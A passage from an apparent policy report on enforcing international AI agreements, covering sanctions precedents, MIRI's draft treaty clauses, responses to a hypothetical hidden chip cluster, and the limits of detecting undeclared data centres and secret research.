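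Sanctions are also slow. The average successful episode lasted 4.4 years, and the average failure 8.5. Sanctions working at their usual pace could stop a violator from training its next few models, but would come far too late for the first one, which a large cluster could finish in days. Hufbauer recommends imposing them at full strength from the start, because gradual pressure gives the target time to rally its population and adapt. Chayes and Chayes would begin with persuasion, which takes time. An initial freeze would leave time for talks, and heavy sanctions could follow at once if the government refused the freeze.

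All these rates understate what sanctions policy achieves because, as Miller pointed out, they leave out the governments that the threat deterred from starting. Other governments start but give in once threatened. Hufbauer's examples are Paraguay, where a threat reversed a coup in 1996, and the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes. The political scientist Daniel Drezner examined American economic pressure more systematically in 2003 and found that targets often made concessions before any sanctions began.

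Threats that succeed at this stage resolve the easier cases. A government that lets sanctions begin has usually heard the threat and decided that it can withstand the sanctions. Their success rate once imposed is therefore a fair guide to what will happen after a determined government has refused to back down, as is often the case when the goal is compliance.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American intelligence discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's edge and facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide a missile defence. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Krasnoyarsk radar was 700 km from the nearest border and pointed northeast across Siberia. The Soviet Union had earlier built radars as far as 400 km inside its borders, and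 some observers thought the United States had encouraged it to go further by staying silent about them.

The United States demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, and made progress on future arms agreements depend on its removal. For years the Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted. In 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the site. The violation could be fully reversed because the radar had never gone into operation, and any country with imaging satellites could watch the dismantling.

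Chayes and Chayes regard this as persuasion at its best, since years of argument removed one excuse after another. But the United States was also withholding something the Soviet Union wanted, which looks more like enforcement. The Soviet government had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted arms cuts and better relations with the West much more than his predecessors had. In the formula above, the radar was therefore worth less to him and relief was worth more. It is hard to say how long the dispute would have continued without him.

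The United States could also wait, because one unfinished radar did not threaten its security. The two sides kept the rest of the treaty in force throughout, and Washington never seriously pursued withdrawal. An unfinished data centre would allow similar time for persuasion if inspectors found it before anybody trained a model there. Once the chips were running, six years of argument would be too slow to stop the first model.

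### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that about thirty American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled.

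In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which it later identified as the 9M729. By 2017 it said Russia had begun deploying the missile. It demanded that Russia verifiably destroy the missiles and their launchers, and in December 2018 it gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 500 km and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. Russia put the missile on display in January 2019, but a display cannot show how far a missile can fly. The United States left the treaty that August, and Russia kept the missiles.

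The violation was reversible, as the two countries had already destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the same treaty. But they lacked an agreed way to establish the facts, since the inspectors had left long before and Russia never admitted a violation. A dispute over an AI data centre could take the same form, because a tour of the building would not show visitors what the chips were computing.

The United States also had little to offer. Its main inducement was the survival of the treaty, which was worth something only if Russia preferred mutual limits to none. Leaving the treaty was a weak punishment because it freed Russia to deploy openly what it had been deploying in secret. The United States had its own reason to leave, since China had never joined and had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

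The enforcement school's simplest remedy is to punish cheating by suspending the agreement for a while. In Downs and colleagues' tariff model, this hurts the cheater because both sides do better with the agreement than without it. But a government that expected to win an AI race would not mind losing a treaty that stopped it from racing. Other states would need to threaten something it did value, such as its supply of chips or its access to their markets.

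### Iran and the value of relief

Iran began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1990s, and an opposition group exposed part of it in 2002. IAEA inspectors found Iran in violation of its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The United States added much heavier sanctions of its own. The US Treasury made foreign companies choose between American financial markets and business in Iran, and most chose the markets, according to a response published with Hufbauer's essay. Sabotage and cyberattacks slowed the programme during the same period, so sanctions were not the only pressure on Iran.

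In 2015 Iran signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of it, put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage and accept extensive inspections. In return, the other governments would lift their nuclear sanctions. Each Iranian step was specific, and inspectors could verify it. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, known as its breakout time, rose from two or three months to about a year.

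Both sides could also reverse their steps. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, but it kept the stored centrifuges and its scientists' knowledge. The other governments prepared for Iranian cheating with a procedure called snapback, which let any of them restore the UN sanctions without facing a veto. Iran therefore had good reason to expect the pressure to return if it broke its promises.

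Iran had no similar protection if another party broke its commitments. In May 2018 the United States withdrew and began to restore its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. The Trump administration objected that the deal was too weak and did not address Iran's missiles or its part in regional conflicts. Critics also doubted that inspectors would catch a hidden project. These were serious complaints about what the deal covered, but Iran had not agreed to the things it left out. The United States now made twelve demands, including an end to Iran's support for armed groups across the Middle East, so Iran would have to concede far more to get sanctions lifted.

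Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept to the deal at first and cut back its compliance as the American sanctions intensified. It exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level in 2019 and began enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade, in 2021. By 2024 American officials put its breakout time at one or two weeks. The renewed sanctions did severe economic damage, but the Iranian government had stopped once and seen the sanctions return anyway, so it had much less reason than before to expect that stopping again would bring lasting relief.

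In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The bombing wrecked much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but it also made the rest of the programme harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer account for some 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, about ten times the agency's "significant quantity". UN sanctions returned that September after Britain, France and Germany used the snapback procedure. By then the attacks had served the goal of deterrence by destroying equipment, but compliance was further away than in 2016, when Iran was within the limits and inspectors could confirm it.

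Whether a case like this counts as a sanctions success depends on when someone assesses it. Hufbauer called the Iranian sanctions a "marginal failure" in 2014, the year before the deal. In 2019, CNAS described the financial sanctions of the Obama years as a success that had made Washington policymakers more confident about using such measures. Both judgements were reasonable. The sanctions did change Iran's conduct, and the change lasted until about a year after the relief ended.

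An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, particularly because the United States would be one of the states promising relief. A treaty ratified by the Senate would be somewhat harder to abandon than the Iran deal, which was a political commitment, though a president might still find a way out. Parties could also make relief harder to take back. If a government received money or locked chips as soon as it dismantled a forbidden cluster, a later administration could not easily recover them, whereas it could quickly revoke permission to buy chips. But relief that enforcers cannot withdraw also leaves them with less to threaten if the government cheats again. Providing relief in instalments, each after an inspection, would limit what either side could lose at any one time.

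## What draft AI agreements would do about a violation

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI probably has the most detailed response clauses of any AI proposal. To compare it with the others, this section uses a hypothetical case. Two years after an agreement takes effect, a contractor tells a foreign embassy that a former factory in state A holds 5,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images are consistent with the tip. The chips are not on any register, and nobody outside the site knows whether they have been used to train a banned model. They are worth about $156 million at the 2025 price of H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the strictest draft, in just under six days.

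### MIRI's draft, article by article

State A has already broken Article V, which gives each party 120 days after the agreement takes effect to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared facility. It may also have broken Article IV, which bans large training runs. The table lists the clauses that could apply and the goal each mainly serves.

| Article | What it requires or allows | Time limit | Goal |
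|---|---|---|---|
| IV | A party that discovers a banned training run must report and halt it | None given | Compliance |
| VII | Operators must switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify | None given | Both |
| X | Challenge inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours of the call | Both |
| XI, paragraph 1 | The accused state must answer another party's concern | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | Compliance |
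| XI, paragraph 3 | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, a call for sanctions | None given | Mostly compliance; surrender also serves deterrence |
| XII | "Protective actions", from cyberattacks to military force | None given | Deterrence, by disruption |
| XV | A state that leaves must give up its large clusters | 12 months' notice | Deterrence, by denial |

A party that suspected state A of a violation could first send it a notice under Article XI, which state A would have five days to answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar answer. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter deadline because digital projects move quickly, and they accept that it may still be too long. In five days the factory could perform about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than the ceiling for training a new model. But it could pass the draft's lower ceiling for further training of an existing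 model, 10^23 FLOP, in about 14 hours, before state A had to acknowledge the notice.

Those figures may be too low. Scher and colleagues assume a faster number format and 50% utilisation in their calculation for a 16-chip cluster. At that rate, 5,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under two and a half days. State A could begin training on the day it received the question and finish before its answer was due.

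Other parties can also request a challenge inspection immediately if they have "credible information". If the Executive Council approves, state A must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from other states may watch it and search anyone who leaves. The chips would fill 625 eight-chip servers, so state A would struggle to remove them unnoticed, but a technician could erase the logs in an afternoon. State A and the requesting party must both approve the inspectors. A country need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year, so if state A had spread the chips over 25 buildings, five could go uninspected until the following year.

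Article VII comes close to the freeze that would give the parties time to talk. If the agreement's technical body cannot be sure that chips are not doing something prohibited, their operators must switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. However, the article mainly covers declared facilities and sets no deadline for the shutdown. Drafters could make it more useful by requiring operators to cut the power as soon as the council calls an inspection, whether or not the site is registered.

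If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict state A's AI activities, demand that state A surrender the chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. Surrendering the chips would remove the means for further training, but it is a light punishment, because a government that expected its model to provide a military lead would consider $156 million a small price.

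### Protective actions

Article XII allows a party to act alone when it has "credible evidence" that a state is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in breach of the agreement. That party can sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. These measures are meant as a last resort. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first.

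It is unclear whether the factory would qualify. Under Article II, parties must assume that unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence, but nobody has shown that any training took place here. Article XII covers breaches of the chip register, though the evidence must point to activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence). State A would say that idle chips don't prove this aim, and its accusers would reply that no state would hide $156 million of chips for an ordinary use such as running a chatbot. Each party would have to decide for itself, and one that believed the factory was days from finishing a dangerous model would surely call it an emergency.

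These actions serve the deterrence goal, but the draft's conditions for ending them suit the compliance goal. The acting state must publish a statement as soon as security permits, naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, state A verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or the acting state decides that the threat has passed. State A would therefore know how to end the action. But the conditions do not mention model weights, so it could meet them and keep any model it had trained.

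Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit. They spell it out because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and because written rules may help prevent misuse. Under their draft, parties also promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation or retaliate against it. That promise might restrain uninvolved parties, but a government whose data centre had just been bombed would be unlikely to keep it.

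### What a veto would stop

The Executive Council needs consensus for every "proactive" decision, so either of its first members, the United States and China, can block such a decision. Each can also veto decisions by the technical body. The draft does not require an accused member to recuse itself. If state A were one of these two countries, it could block the inspection of its own factory. It could presumably also block the finding of a violation, the demand for its chips and the call for sanctions. A smaller state could escape all of these if one council member protected it.

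A veto cannot stop a protective action, because a party can begin one on its own evidence and the council reviews it only afterwards. If the acting state sat on the council, it could presumably veto any criticism too. A veto can therefore block most of the steps that serve the compliance goal but not the use of force, which is probably the draft's most serious flaw. A government whose request for an inspection was vetoed could still impose its own sanctions, but its only other options would be to do nothing or attack.

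Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they doubt that any agreement could work without both countries and because, they say, no text can stop a state from defending itself as it sees fit. They limit the harm a veto can do to verification by requiring the technical body to give both countries all the information it has, so neither could use a veto to keep inspectors' reports from the other.

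Another version of the text, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets up a very different council. It has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and approves inspections and most other measures by majority. If all 15 voted, eight could send inspectors to the factory even if state A were the United States or China, though a nuclear power might not obey such a vote. MIRI calls this version illustrative and notes that its drafters are not experts in international law, so the voting rule is best read as a starting point for negotiators.

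The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation and treat it as a sign of a more serious one, as nuclear inspectors do. This would work better under the majority rule than under the consensus rule, which lets a council member veto an inspection of itself and so avoid having to refuse it.

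### Leaving the agreement

State A might respond to the discovery by withdrawing. Under Article XV, a party may leave after giving 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause with 90 days' notice. Unusually, during the 12 months the withdrawing state must hand over or disable, under supervision, all its clusters above the 16-chip limit and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other states may still take protective actions against it.

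These terms stop a state from keeping computing power it built up under the agreement's protection if it later withdraws. They also make openly withdrawing a poor response to the discovery, since state A would lose its declared data centres as well as the factory.

A dishonest exit is harder to prevent. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. Their draft sets no date within the 12-month notice period by which a withdrawing state must give up its clusters. If the 5,000 chips ran for the whole year, they could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 60 times the ceiling. If the United States or China withdrew, it would also remain on the council during the notice period and could veto plans for the custody of its own chips.

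Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they chose to leave out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. Several countries could hold licences that chips need to keep working, or the parties could put important data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner left the agreement. None of these measures would depend on the goodwill of the departing country at the time. But few governments would want a switch in their own data centres that a rival could use as a weapon.

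### When the evidence is weak

An inspection may be inconclusive, for example if inspectors can count the chips in a factory but the logs are missing. Baker and colleagues list five responses to inconclusive evidence, in rising order of severity. Enforcers could begin by asking the inspected state to explain, ideally through a standing commission of experts whose job is to clear up misunderstandings.

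They could then investigate state A more closely. Inspectors could interview the people who built the site, supplied its power or handled its purchases, since they might know what it was for. Analysts could also study more satellite images and check a larger sample of the work at state A's declared data centres. Similarly, when a nuclear plant's figures are inconsistent, the IAEA has the plant's inventory counted again. A recount is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep good records.

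If doubts remained, state A could allow more intrusive checks. To protect secrets, automated tests would normally report only whether a computation had followed the rules. Enforcers could ask for tests that reveal more, and eventually for permission to read state A's code themselves. In an extreme case, they could demand that state A switch off some or all of its clusters while they investigated.

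The last option is a partial penalty, or a penalty applied with some probability. If the full penalty for a banned training run were 20 and enforcers thought there was a 40% chance that one had taken place, they could impose 8. Baker and colleagues want to deter a state from splitting a large violation into several incidents, each too unclear to punish. However, honest states would sometimes be penalized too. That is less troubling here because state A certainly hid the chips, whether or not it used them for a banned run.

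The questions and investigations serve the compliance goal, the partial penalty serves deterrence, and the pause serves both. Baker and colleagues worry about the economic cost of a pause, which would be high for a data centre with millions of customers. For a hidden cluster, though, the pause should come first, because it has no customers who would be affected.

Their slower sequence would suit a looser agreement better, because they are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. In three months, 5,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 16 times the strictest ceiling. They also observe that parties can usually speed up checks by paying for more of them, but that saving a few hours matters little if governments then deliberate for days. With this factory, governments would need to shorten their deliberation.

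### Seizure, fines and locked chips

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, divide enforcement into proactive and reactive parts and compare it to taxation. Employers withhold payroll tax before paying wages, and the tax office later pursues anyone who has underpaid. Similarly, licences and limits built into chips would stop most banned training runs before they started (denial). If a violation occurred anyway, regulators would seize the illicit chips or fine the data centre.

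Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often cite a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. The 5,000 chips would need about 58 days to complete a banned run of that size, so regulators who seized them within a few weeks might still be in time. Regulators might not need to enter the building if they had the hardware Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, which would let an authority shut down an oversized cluster remotely or would shut it down automatically. The paper also proposes offline licensing, so regulators might stop a chip by letting its licence lapse.

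These measures would work well if a company had hidden the chips from state A's government. But if the government owned the factory, its regulators would have to fine it, and other states could seize the chips only by force. The comparison with taxes then fails, because no tax office has authority over governments.

Hardware could make some of these decisions unnecessary. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish agreements based on verification from agreements based on rulesets. Both rely on a secure processor beside each AI chip. Under an agreement based on verification, the processor's records would show whether the chips had trained a banned model, but governments would still have to respond. Under one based on rulesets, the hardware would block the training run, so no council would have to meet to decide on a response.

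A hardware lock also suits the compliance goal unusually well. An authority could switch chips back on soon after state A registered them, and switch them off again if state A cheated, which is quicker than lifting and reimposing sanctions. But Aarne and Petrie warn that one group of countries might exploit a flaw in the licence system to restrict another group's chips. One of their remedies is to give each device two security processors, one from each side, and have it lock down if the two disagree. Neither side could then secretly loosen the rules, but a fault in either processor could shut down a chip whose owner had complied.

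None of this helps if the 5,000 chips lack the processor or if somebody has tampered with it. Aarne and Petrie would thoroughly test one in every thousand new devices. If state A had corrupted 5,000 of them at the plant, testers would have a 99.3% chance of picking at least one. The sampling would miss chips made before the scheme began and devices altered after delivery. Aarne and Petrie rely on registers, chip tracking and intelligence services to detect attacks like these, and on the fear of retaliation to deter them. The outcome would again depend on whether other states were willing to punish state A.

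| Proposal | What would happen to the 5,000 chips | How quickly | What would end the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Inspection and questions, then surrender, sanctions or protective actions | Access 24 hours after the council's call; explanation in 5 days; no deadline for a finding | For protective actions, a certified halt, surrender of the chips or the acting state's decision; for sanctions, nothing specified |
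| Baker and colleagues | Questions, closer investigation, more intrusive checks, a pause, a partial penalty | No fixed times | Mainly evidence that settles the doubt |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Seizure and a fine, or shutdown if the chips allow it | At once if shutdown is automatic; otherwise when regulators act | Payment of the fine; seizure would probably be permanent |
| Aarne and Petrie, verification only | The chips' records reveal what they did, and states respond | As fast as governments decide | Whatever those governments agree |
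| Aarne and Petrie, hardware enforces the rules | The chips refuse a banned run | At once | For a lapsed licence, renewal |

### Correction and confession

State A's reason to cooperate depends heavily on what would end each measure, shown in the last column. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, state A can read in advance what would end a military strike, but not what would end sanctions or extra monitoring, or whether it would ever get its chips back. If lifting a measure took the same consensus as imposing it, one council member could keep the measure in place after state A had done everything asked of it. State A would then have little reason to expect relief, and it would take much more pressure to make it comply. Drafters could reverse the default, so that sanctions lapsed a month after inspectors confirmed that state A had corrected the violation, unless the council agreed to extend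 them.

The draft also gives a government little reason to admit a violation. Suppose an election brings in new ministers who discover the factory and do not want it. Article V forbids them from destroying the chips without supervision. They could add the chips to the register, which each party must update at least every 90 days. If they found a banned training run, they would have to report and halt it. But the draft does not promise them milder treatment than if foreign inspectors had found the site.

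If the penalty is 20 and the ministers see a 40% chance that someone else will find the factory, the expected penalty for staying silent is 8. Confessing is worthwhile only if it brings a penalty below 8, so halving the penalty to 10 for those who confess would not be enough. If the chance of discovery rose to 60%, the expected penalty for silence would be 12, and the ministers would have reason to confess and accept the halved penalty.

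Whistleblowers could raise that chance. The draft forbids retaliation against people who report hidden chips and offers them and their families asylum. These protections cover public officials, so a civil servant who reported the factory would be protected, but a government that reported it would gain nothing. A reduced penalty for governments that came forward before anyone asked would correct this. It should apply only if they handed over the chips with their records intact. Otherwise, a state could finish training its model, erase the logs and then confess.

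## How much AI development can be hidden, and for how long

A contractor revealed the factory in state A. If he had kept quiet, inspectors would have had to search a whole country's buildings for 5,000 chips, and the evidence suggests that searches begin to fail at about that number of chips.

### Known chips, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three sub-problems. Inspectors have to stop the operators of monitored data centres from running banned jobs ("preventing escape from the control regime"), make sure that newly made chips go only to monitored data centres ("preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition"), and find older chips that nobody declared ("detecting hidden capacity").

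Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitoring known sites and tracking new chips will stay manageable even if the compute threshold falls a long way. Inspectors at a monitored site can watch each chip, and if they still can't tell what the chips are doing, they can cut the power to the whole building. New chips come from so few plants that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Hidden chips are harder to find because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings of that size to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as facilities shrink, inspectors will lose the ability to detect hidden chips before the other two tasks become unmanageable. If tracking new chips works, though, inspectors have to search only for chips that predate the agreement.

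The more hopeful assessments mostly concern places that inspectors can enter. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules on development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing purpose-built monitoring hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that auditors living inside the known laboratories would easily spot banned training runs, because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment. Both may well be right, but auditors at declared laboratories could not see work done at undeclared ones.

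### How size affects detection

The main signs of a data centre are its cooling equipment and power demand, and both are less distinctive in smaller data centres. The table uses figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see from outside | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
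| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Still, 3% of a country's smaller buildings is a large number, so the towers are a reason to look more closely but don't prove that the building is a data centre.

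Data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. If a data centre draws only 0.1 MW, there are millions of ordinary businesses with similar demand.

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW rests on one piece of open research, a satellite image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed every one below. But the sample contained only four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so it gives no information about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites in general, because a classifier that found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of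 the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study cannot establish the smallest size anyone could detect, and intelligence agencies may already do better.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW, and only about 500 data centres in the world exceed 10 MW. Estimates of how far concealment shifts the limits are mostly guesswork, because the best evidence would come from intelligence agencies, which don't publish their failures.

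Other methods can narrow the search. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of firms that supply data centres, since a large site needs many specialised components besides chips. Inspectors could also visit new declared data centres to check for hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues still expect that a well-hidden site with strict security would be hard to find with any of these methods.

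### Chips without a known owner

Besides searching buildings, inspectors could subtract the chips they can account for from the number ever made. Epoch AI's tracing of 15.7 million frontier chips leaves 4.5 million without a named owner. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes.

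Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is inferred. Many of these chips presumably do ordinary commercial work, and China could declare them if it joined an agreement. But Barnett points out that smuggled chips may lack the financial and supply-chain records inspectors would use to check a declaration. The uncertainty in the estimate is also far larger than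 a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which would be about 1.5% of the median.

Barnett also notes that even a small untracked share can amount to a dangerous number of chips. If governments registered 99.9% of 20.2 million chips, which would be an extraordinary achievement, about 20,000 would still be untracked.

### How long a hidden cluster needs

The times below assume, as before, that each H100 achieves 40% of its rated 10^15 operations per second. The strictest draft's figure for 16 H100s supports this rating, since it works out to 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, but the fraction achieved varies more.

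| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The danger from a hidden cluster therefore depends heavily on how much training compute dangerous capabilities require. If they require 10^26 FLOP, a site with 1,000 chips is no threat for years unless algorithms improve. If 10^24 FLOP is enough, the same site, which probably looks like a supermarket in satellite images, needs only a month.

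Arms control negotiators have argued about inspection intervals before. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

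Three or even seven inspections a year would probably miss a short training run. If inspectors already suspected the right building and visited it on random days, seven visits a year would give them a 44% chance of arriving during a 29-day run and a 5% chance of arriving during a 3-day run. With three visits, the chances would be 22% and 2%. Either schedule would almost certainly include a visit during a 290-day run. The strictest draft lets a country refuse further challenge inspections after 20 in a year, which is an average of one every 18 days for the entire country. Even the one-month detection goal that nuclear inspectors set for their most sensitive materials would be too slow to catch a 3-day run in progress.

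Daley writes that a system that finds a banned run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". He recommends continuous records from the chips during training and a rapid procedure for challenges. These records would solve the timing problem at declared sites, but a hidden cluster would not supply them.

Inspectors have longer than the table suggests, because a violator has to acquire chips and prepare a building before training starts. Construction can take many months and may leave traces in permits, company documents or local news. Epoch AI used such traces to confirm many of the sites in its catalogue. When the cluster is large and the threshold is low, most of the opportunity to detect the project comes before the violator switches on the chips.

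### How algorithmic progress shrinks the target

All these times assume today's training methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to match, in one month, a model that today takes 10,000 chips running for a month to train.

| Years from now | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 10 times a year | Falling 60 times a year |
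|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,000 | 170 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 370 | 10 | Less than 1 |

At the slowest rate, the project shrinks within about two years from a size that satellites can mostly find to one they mostly can't. It falls below the strictest draft's limit of 16 unregistered H100s in just under six years. At the fastest rate, it falls below that limit in about a year and a half. The fastest rate seems unlikely to last for several years, since three years of it would mean a 216,000-fold improvement, but even at the slowest rate an agreement would be fairly short-lived.

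The parties could respond by lowering the compute threshold, which would help at monitored sites but would not help find hidden ones. Barnett thinks governments could no longer control AI through computing power if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A limit on training also does not stop existing models from becoming more capable by running for longer on each problem.

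Scher and colleagues believe their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that new development methods could weaken it. Its restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut worldwide effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the factor of 3 a year would become about 1.12, and the factor of 60 about 1.5. Shrinking a 10,000-chip project to 1,000 chips would then take about 21 years at the slow rate and five to six at the fast rate. Progress may not slow in proportion to effort, particularly if AI systems take over much of the research. But the calculation suggests that even an imperfect research ban could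 give inspectors many more years of useful searching for data centres.

### Training across many small sites

A violator might also use distributed training, which splits a training run among many small sites that exchange results over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes this as a gap in the strictest draft. The draft already forbade training a banned model across a network of small clusters, but each cluster could be too small to require registration, and inspectors who found one might not be able to show that it was part of a network.

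A MIRI researcher simulated networks of this kind to judge how serious the gap was, extrapolating from published experiments to larger runs than anyone has tried. The institute then changed the draft so that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s, must also be registered. In the simulation, secretly training a frontier-scale model after this change costs nearly twice as much and requires five times as many sites.

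MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret, because it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit each of them. That seems right for frontier-scale models, if the extrapolation holds, but the argument is less reassuring for a model just over the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which would need far fewer sites and people. Barnett lists further responses, including a lower registration limit and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic, although a competent adversary might evade the traffic monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that better algorithms and distributed training also make it hard to protect indirect checks on chip use against a determined cheat, and it recommends work on secure chips instead.

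Baker and colleagues make a point similar to MIRI's about people. They argue that a very decentralised network would probably need many accomplices, so interviews and whistleblowers could expose it even when satellites could not. Since a single large site is visible, the hardest project to find is a single small site with a small, loyal staff. Its main disadvantage is that it is slow.

### Finding secret research

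Research is easier to hide than training. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight H100s can perform in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

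The other half needed more. Practitioners also report that many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models, and some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A secret team would eventually need a larger cluster to learn whether its ideas worked. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for unpublished methods. This could catch a team that developed an idea in secret and then tried to use it on a large declared cluster, but not a team that also had a large hidden cluster.

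Secret teams also need skilled people, who are scarce. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI, and fewer may be able to really advance the field. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. If dozens of prominent researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same city, foreign intelligence services would probably investigate.

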